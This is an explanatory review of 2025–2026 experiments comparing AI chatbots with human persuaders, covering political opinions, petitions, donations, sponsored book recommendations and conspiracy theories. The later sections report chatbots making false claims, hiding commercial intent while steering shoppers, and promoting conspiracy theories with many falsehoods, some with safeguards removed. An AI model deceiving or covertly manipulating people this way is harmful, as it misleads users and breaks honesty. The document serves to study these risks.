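*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in a series of experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, three of them about political opinions. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then matched them at random, in real time, with an AI system or a person who argued for that position, or with ChatGPT-4o for a control conversation unrelated to politics.

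The two parties took turns writing, and a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. Participants then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all were instructed to persuade by providing information.

The researchers tested the AI against four groups of people, three of them chosen for their skill at persuasion. The first group was 132 ordinary Prolific users. For the second, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change opinions, and invited roughly the top tenth. The third was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions themselves and earned £30 an hour for researching them in advance. The fourth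 was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary users competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
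| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last column pools the three experiments and compares each group with AI's average effect across them, about 12.9 points. On this measure, AI's lead over the debaters is 4.6 points. It rises to 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with the AI systems in their own experiment. The pooled figure is more cautious and makes the groups easier to compare.

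Even the most persuasive individuals seem to have been less persuasive than AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for everyone in the first two experiments, and the highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same analysis. The method may understate the best individuals' effects, because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average and an ordinary user held only about eight conversations. But even without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, whereas chance alone would have produced about 16 if everybody had been exactly as good as AI.

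AI led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It did particularly well with participants who initially opposed the position. Of those who talked to AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different human groups. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

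However, canvassers and debaters learned their skills by speaking, and they may have lost much of what makes them good when they had to type. AI beat them in text, where it also raised more money for charity than canvassers did, but the experiments don't show that it would beat them on a doorstep or in a debating hall. The participants were also dealing with strangers. AI might not have the same lead over a friend, since friends' texts about voting seem to work much better than an organisation's.

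### The advantage of writing quickly

People type much more slowly than they read. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, or some 34 words a minute, including the time they spent thinking. Most adults can read around 240 words a minute, so a participant who talked to a debater spent most of the conversation waiting. The AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered in less than a second. (The gap would probably be smaller in speech.)

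To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried coaching the people and slowing down the AI. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, check how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what AI would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may have been due to chance.

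The researchers also held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models only loosely obeyed instructions about length, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average back into line. Suppose they want an average of 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of the messages. For the rest, it has to average:

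(51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words

| Persuader in the second experiment | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Exchanges | Effect compared with full-speed AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | – |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | −4.1 |

At human speed, AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Since participants got fast or slow AI at random, this is good evidence that length and speed together cause much of AI's lead. People stayed for almost as many exchanges with the slow version as with the fast one, so quitting early does not explain why the slow version was less persuasive.

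We can't tell from this whether length or speed matters more, because the researchers shortened the AI's replies and slowed them down at the same time. Nobody tested long, slow replies or short, immediate ones. The slow AI also kept its instructions to persuade with information, which may not be the best way to persuade someone in fifty words.

The experiment's rules put human persuaders at a greater disadvantage than usual. To keep people from using AI to write their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph with three statistics. That might reduce AI's lead on familiar questions, though prepared text is less useful when the other person raises something unexpected.

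### Whether the number of claims explains it

The researchers think AI benefits from writing more because it can make more fact-checkable claims. They used software to pick out the claims in each conversation and check them against the web. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed.

They then compared the average number of claims with the average effect on opinion in 13 groups, each made up of one kind of human persuader or one version of AI in a particular experiment. The two were very closely related, with a straight line accounting for 89 per cent of the variation between the groups (R² = 0.89). The line uses a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.

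The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, so it doesn't mean that claims are 89 per cent of the reason any particular person changed their mind. Nobody varied the number of claims alone. When the researchers slowed the AI down, they also cut its explanations, its examples and its answers to objections, and any of these might have mattered. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which counts against the idea that long messages persuade simply by looking impressive.

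If claims do cause the effect, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular reader. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining them closely, much as the students with little at stake in Chaiken's 1980 experiment relied on how likable the speaker was. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations.

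The debaters' results don't fit the claim-count explanation very well. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but only tied with them. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should have won. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or fitted them more closely to what the other person had just written. When the researchers compared people and AI at the same number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, though this difference could be due to chance.

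Participants' ratings of their partners also support the explanation. Slowing AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they thought the slower AI seemed more human. One would not expect this pattern if fast AI had out-argued people by being warm or lifelike.

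Adjusting for hedges and emphatic words did not reduce the AI's lead in these conversations, which counts against the theory that chatbots persuade because they sound more certain than people do. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders, but it also used fewer emphatic words.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Some of the same researchers had compared AI systems with one another before comparing AI with experts. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants.

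Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, called post-training. This might teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions or, in this case, persuade. The table shows how much various changes to a model added to its effect on people's opinions.

| Change to the AI system | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
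| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will be most persuasive, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use information, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were apparently the same size, so a change in post-training alone seems to have made more difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not said exactly what it changed, so we can't tell from the 3.5-point difference which kind of training makes a model persuasive.

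The researchers' own method of choosing replies is easier to interpret. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked one to send. This made a small open-source model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

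Personalisation did little to make chatbots more persuasive. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots each participant's original opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes details such as age, gender and political party. No method added more than one point. This conflicts with the common view that targeted messages work, which most scholars accept according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). The result shows that tailoring arguments to a stranger's politics is of little use. It doesn't show the same about knowing someone well, because a list of personal details is very different from what a romance fraudster learns about someone in a month.

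The study also tested eight sets of instructions based on different theories of persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Asking it to appeal to the reader's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive, and so did asking it to use deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen and ask about personal experiences. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had been through their developers' own post-training. These figures are lower than the 0.89 in the contest with debaters, but they come from many more conditions.

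### False claims that readers don't notice

Most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were accurate.

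The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive models and settings would move opinions by an average of 15.9 points. In those conditions, AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims don't seem to be the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. It's more likely that a model pushed to produce a lot of facts will get some of them wrong.

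Readers rarely seem to notice when a claim is wrong. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of opinion change.

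Spending a minute checking each of 37 claims would take more than half an hour, over twice as long as the conversation itself. The participants also had no particular reason to check, since nothing they owned was at risk. Someone about to transfer their savings might be more careful, although Whitty's interviews with victims of romance fraud suggest that many are not.

If true and false claims are equally convincing, lying doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive on a question where there are plenty of true things to say, which is good news for honest persuaders. But careless errors don't make it less persuasive either, so there is no penalty for them unless whoever runs the chatbot checks what it writes.

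### Voters and campaign adverts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do, even though opinions about candidates ought to be harder to change than opinions about obscure policies. AI also had a large effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

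The chatbots relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Vargiu and Nai found it worrying that this happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). Participants also knew that AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear how voters would respond in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). People who expect persuasion are often on their guard, so an undisclosed chatbot might do better. But voters, unlike paid participants, can ignore a campaign's chatbot.

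Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of adverts tested on different people in other experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second political video, talk to a chatbot, or watch something unrelated. The video and the chatbots both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

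The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots also did better when they argued against a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because the video for this topic loaded as a blank page. The researchers had to use the result of an earlier experiment instead, adjusted for differences between the participants.

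Wittenberg and colleagues found that a video and its transcript differ only slightly in how much they persuade, so the chatbots' win over video doesn't show that text is the better channel. Chen and colleagues' chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, much more than anyone can say in a minute, and they could respond to objections. People will sit through an advert, but a campaign may find it much harder to get millions of voters to discuss tuition fees with a program.

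Chen and colleagues also found the clearest evidence that more information doesn't always persuade better. They reused, word for word, the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which told chatbots to use information. On average, the instructions made no difference. In a second experiment, in November 2025, the instructions increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

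To find out why, researchers had another AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations rated higher for citing sources, evidence and numbers did not show more opinion change. Suggesting practical steps, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association with opinion change, while challenging the participant's views had a negative one. But a chatbot might suggest calling a representative because the person already agrees, and argue because the person is resisting, so these associations are a poor guide to which strategies change people's minds.

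Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of claims avoids this problem because random assignment gave every group a similar mix of receptive and stubborn people. The two measures also differ, since a chatbot can make thirty factual claims without naming a source or giving a number. The drop in GPT-5's effect is harder to explain away because it came from randomly assigned instructions. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, but their result suggests that telling a model to provide more information can make its messages worse in other ways.

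### Why earlier studies found no advantage

Until recently, researchers generally found that AI was about as persuasive as people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 analysis in which Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments. They found no difference in how well AI and people changed attitudes or behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models and called the earlier findings inconsistent. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and found seven, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models directly with people and met their standards. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, or perhaps half a point on a 0 to 100 scale, which could easily be chance. Results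 varied widely between the studies, but seven are too few to show reliably why.

This meta-analysis provides only limited evidence about current chatbots. Five of its twelve results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single messages instead of conversations. Nearly half of the participants came from one earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which a chatbot did about as well as campaign adverts. Three of the same researchers later ran similar experiments with newer models, and the chatbots did better. Improvements in the models therefore probably explain part of the change.

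Findings also conflict on whether conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in May 2024 with GPT-4, now an old model. Some participants read a single message about immigration or schools, written either for a general audience or for someone with their characteristics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions that prompted them to find their own reasons to change their minds. Most of these methods moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation worked clearly better than a generic message.

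The finding on tailoring is consistent with the *Science* study. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed the 0.4 points that personalisation added in that study. The finding on conversation seems to conflict, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation.

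The difference may come from how much the conversations contained. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, participants spent a few minutes at most in conversation, and the core arguments were much the same as in the single messages. In the *Science* study, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the chatbots time to go well beyond 200 words. Both results make sense if conversation helps mainly by making room for more arguments. That would also explain why asking people to find their own reasons, which gave them no new information, was often the weakest method in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would compare a conversation with a single message of the same length and content.

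In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle reviewed the *Nature* and *Science* studies and described AI as "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". The contest with debaters, which appeared after that review, shows that AI can beat experts by a clear margin, but even the best chatbots moved the average person by only about 13 points out of 100.

### How long the effect lasts

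In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in the political experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who returned, the effect of talking to AI, compared with the control group, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over people had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

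The researchers had registered their main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. Still, 2,782 people took part, and those who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person. The remaining effect of AI could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. This weakens the common objection that participants only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up ten months later.

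The effect also didn't fade faster for AI than for people. About 14 per cent of AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent for people. A faster fade might have been expected because a reader facing 294 words at a time has less chance to think about each point, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

Earlier studies measured opinions sooner and found that more of the persuasive effect remained. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect on voters lasted for more than a month. A campaign that reached people in the last week before an election would only need the effect to last until they voted.

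All these figures come from one conversation about a subject, or a few at most. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading or make it grow.

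## How chatbots get people to give, buy and sign

Ruth could believe every word of Owen's email about his boiler and still not send the £200. The contest between AI and debaters measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot gets people to act.

Getting people to act through text is harder than changing their minds, because a reader who agrees can still close the window, intending to act later.

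People do not always act on their intentions. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination, cites Sheeran's finding that about 47 per cent of people who intended to act did not.

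This loss wouldn't matter much to someone choosing between two messages if the one that changed more opinions also produced more action. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results from 317 studies and found that messages that changed attitudes more also tended to change behaviour more, but experiments with chatbots have not followed that pattern.

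### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants chatted with an AI system for about seven minutes. Most talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. The rest had a control conversation about a neutral subject, such as recycling. The petitions were real and came from campaigning organisations, on subjects including nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

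The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked a button. In the first experiment, participants could also give the organisation part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and earn it another 3p for each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. In both experiments, they could direct some charity money either to the organisation or to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

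| Act | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Directed charity money to the organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus given to the organisation | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks to earn money for the organisation | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effect on signatures is the most convincing, because it appeared in both experiments and was fairly consistent across petitions. The effect on clicking came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant without it. We can't attribute the rise in signatures from the first experiment to the second to newer models, because the researchers also changed the instructions and two of the petitions.

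People gave the organisation only about 8p more of their bonus than the control group did. But the chats were meant to get signatures, not donations, so this is a poor guide to how much money a chatbot could raise.

### Facts change opinions more than they produce signatures

In the first experiment, the researchers tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. Versions that did more to increase support for the petitions did not tend to get more signatures; the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

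These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not people, so a person's opinion could still be related to whether they sign. The researchers could also have missed a moderate correlation, because with only eight strategies it would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and with 15 versions about 0.5.

The effect of giving people facts is better evidence that chatbots can change opinions more without getting more people to act, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, models told to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for models with a variety of other instructions, but the two groups did about equally well at getting signatures (12 points against 13). In the second experiment, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change opinions but came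 last for signatures.

| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| All the strategies, with the model free to choose among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. One appealed to emotion, one told people they were the sort who act on their values, one asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing, and one gave them facts about what one person's action can achieve. The last one also relies on information, but about impact rather than the issue itself. For the petition about pigs, this might be what a supermarket did after an earlier petition, instead of how many sows farmers keep in cages.

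The type of information therefore seems to matter, but not enormously. Even the least effective strategy raised signatures by 16.2 points, and the best single strategy added only 5 more. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,017 typed chats between people, in which one tried to get the other to donate to Save the Children. The type of strategy predicted donations poorly, and people gave less when persuaders tried to make them feel guilty. Persuaders may have turned to guilt when they were already failing, so guilt didn't necessarily cause the lower donations, but another approach would probably still work better.

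Opinions and signatures probably didn't match because the chatbots changed some people's opinions and got others to sign. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mainly among people who had. Someone who has always disliked factory farming has little left to learn from facts about it but may never have got round to signing a petition, whereas someone newly persuaded may not care enough to hand over an email address.

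### Giving away part of a pound

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their contest between AI and human experts with a fundraising test. They assigned 1,528 people to chat with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 to chat with one of 18 professional canvassers, while 341 had a control conversation. Chats with a persuader typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

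The researchers chose a cause that the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, knew well. The firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, because this kind of information had worked in the petition experiments.

| Persuader | Increase in the share of the bonus given (pp) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
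|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Each point equals a penny per person, so Claude raised about 21p more from each participant than the control conversation did, and the canvassers raised about 7p more. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p difference between Claude and the canvassers, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5p to 11.6p.

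Most of Claude's 14.7p lead came from larger gifts. Donors who had talked to Claude gave about 13p more on average than donors who had talked to a canvasser. The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with Claude, so even if all those extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6p of the lead.

Participants' ratings don't clearly show what Claude did better. They rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals. The largest gap was for helping them plan how to act, although Claude's instructions were to talk about impact. As the researchers point out, people who felt convinced may have given their partner higher marks for everything. The researchers also didn't slow Claude down in this experiment, so we don't know whether the speed and length of its replies mattered as much for donations as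 they seem to have for opinions.

Canvassers normally work in person, but here they could only type. This may have made them much less effective, since a charity's appeal can raise more when people hear it than when they read it. The result shows that Claude was better than the canvassers at raising money in a text chat. The study did not compare AI with face-to-face fundraising, so a charity that replaced its canvassers with a chatbot because of this result would be taking a considerable risk.

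About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. That would matter a great deal to a charity that depends on monthly donations, but it hardly matters for a one-off gift, since the charity already has the money.

### Choosing a sponsored book

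Unlike a charity, a shop usually deals with people who have already decided to buy something, so it only has to influence which product they pick. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers' software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and labelled them as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

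Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and could swipe through a row of the model's recommendations. The persuasion was in writing, though the communication wasn't quite text-only.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the sponsored books and let them decide again.

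| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Kept it after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
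| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade did. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference may be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. The researchers tested the labels about three weeks after the unlabelled version, on a new group of people, so this comparison is a little less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, more than half of the people who were warned chose a sponsored book, so disclosure gave them limited protection.

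Hiding the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive but made its bias much harder to detect. Only 14.6 per cent of people noticed any bias, which is not significantly more than on the search page. Those who reported bias on the search page were little better than chance at naming the sponsored books, so about a tenth of people may report bias regardless of what they see. When the chatbot persuaded openly, few people noticed bias, but those who did could usually identify the books it was promoting.

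The low figure for the labelled version is harder to interpret, because the 60 per cent who reported no bias had not necessarily missed the labels. They could have seen that a book was sponsored and still thought that the chatbot had described it fairly.

Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots praised sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one. The chatbots also added caveats to the other books or made them sound dull. Neglecting or criticising the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored book did. This is only an association, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, but it suggests that checking facts would do little to help a shopper. Outright false claims were rare, and a dull but accurate description of a good book gives the reader no reason to look it up.

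Learning the truth changed few people's decisions. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, about 152 of the 404 participants had kept their book. After the researchers explained what had happened, 26 switched to the dollar and 5 switched to the book. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with active persuasion, and by an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page.

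The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. It could also mean that the sponsored books were good. The software had chosen them at random from a list of popular titles, so on average they were no worse than the others, and a reader who picked one lost very little. Participants weren't strongly attached to their choices either, since roughly two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40. A shop that wanted to get rid of poor or overpriced products would be giving its chatbot a harder task, and its customers might be angrier when they found out.

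### Small stakes and paid participants

Nobody in these experiments had to spend money they already had. The £1 came from the researchers, the book was free, and signing took an email address and a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in their first petition experiment, but even people with £2 or £4 to give away donated only 12p more than the control group. Ten minutes of chat might have much less effect on someone deciding whether to set up a monthly donation, change their vote or have a vaccination, all of which the researchers list as questions for future work.

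The participants were also volunteers paid to have the conversation, whereas a charity's chatbot would first have to get people to talk to it. For political action, the researchers suspect that getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. Shopping may be an exception, because customers start those conversations themselves.

People may also be less careful in a university-approved study because they reasonably assume that nobody will cheat them. A request for money from an unknown chatbot might make them more careful. But a chatbot outside a study can message the same person again the next day, as the fraudsters in Whitty's interviews usually did for weeks before asking for a large sum.

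## Deception and emotional pressure by chatbots

A chatbot can manipulate someone by lying, by hiding what it is or what it wants, or by making the person feel guilty or afraid. Lying seems to make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, and a false identity can go undetected through a week of daily messages. The evidence that guilt and fear make a chatbot more persuasive is much weaker, at least when people have just started talking to it.

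### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Readers of political arguments rarely noticed a chatbot's false claims, but most of those claims were probably careless errors. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate deception. In four experiments, the researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how strongly they believed it from 0 to 100. One person suspected that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. A fact-checking program judged about nine in ten of the theories to be false. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI system that argued either for or against the theory, and asked them to rate their belief again.

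The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the AI's claims were clearly false when it argued for the theory. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
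| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one, but large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who were given the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those given the case for it.

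No participant had a control conversation, so these figures are before-and-after changes in belief. Control groups in earlier experiments of this kind barely changed their beliefs, so the true effects are probably close to the figures here.

GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, with or without its safeguards. When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations and refused outright in another 16 per cent, so people ended up believing the theory less than when they started. A company can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse, but only one of the four recent models in the study resisted it. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the table is a poor guide to which company's chatbot is safest now.

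Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but made little difference to how well it debunked them. This was partly because it stopped promoting the theory in 15 per cent of conversations, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less convincing than before.

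The chatbot still persuaded people, and it didn't need many lies to do so. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A chatbot might truthfully point out that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, but leave out that there is no sign of one in this case. A reader who checked every sentence would find no errors, but philosophers who define manipulation as trickery would count this as manipulation because it directs attention away from what matters.

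People also seemed to like the chatbot that misled them. In the first two experiments, they rated it as more informative and less adversarial than the chatbot that argued against their theory, and thought its arguments were better. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the honest chatbot had to contradict them.

### What a correction achieved

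If participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them after their second rating that the AI had misled them. In another conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

This is good news, but the correction was close to ideal. The person received it immediately, with an admission of the deception, and it addressed the specific claims they had just read. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get a general one weeks later from a source they distrust.

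People were also more careful about what they would repeat than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and even that increase could be due to chance. This matters because a lie does less damage if the people who believe it don't pass it on. However, the experiment measured only intentions, since nobody published anything.

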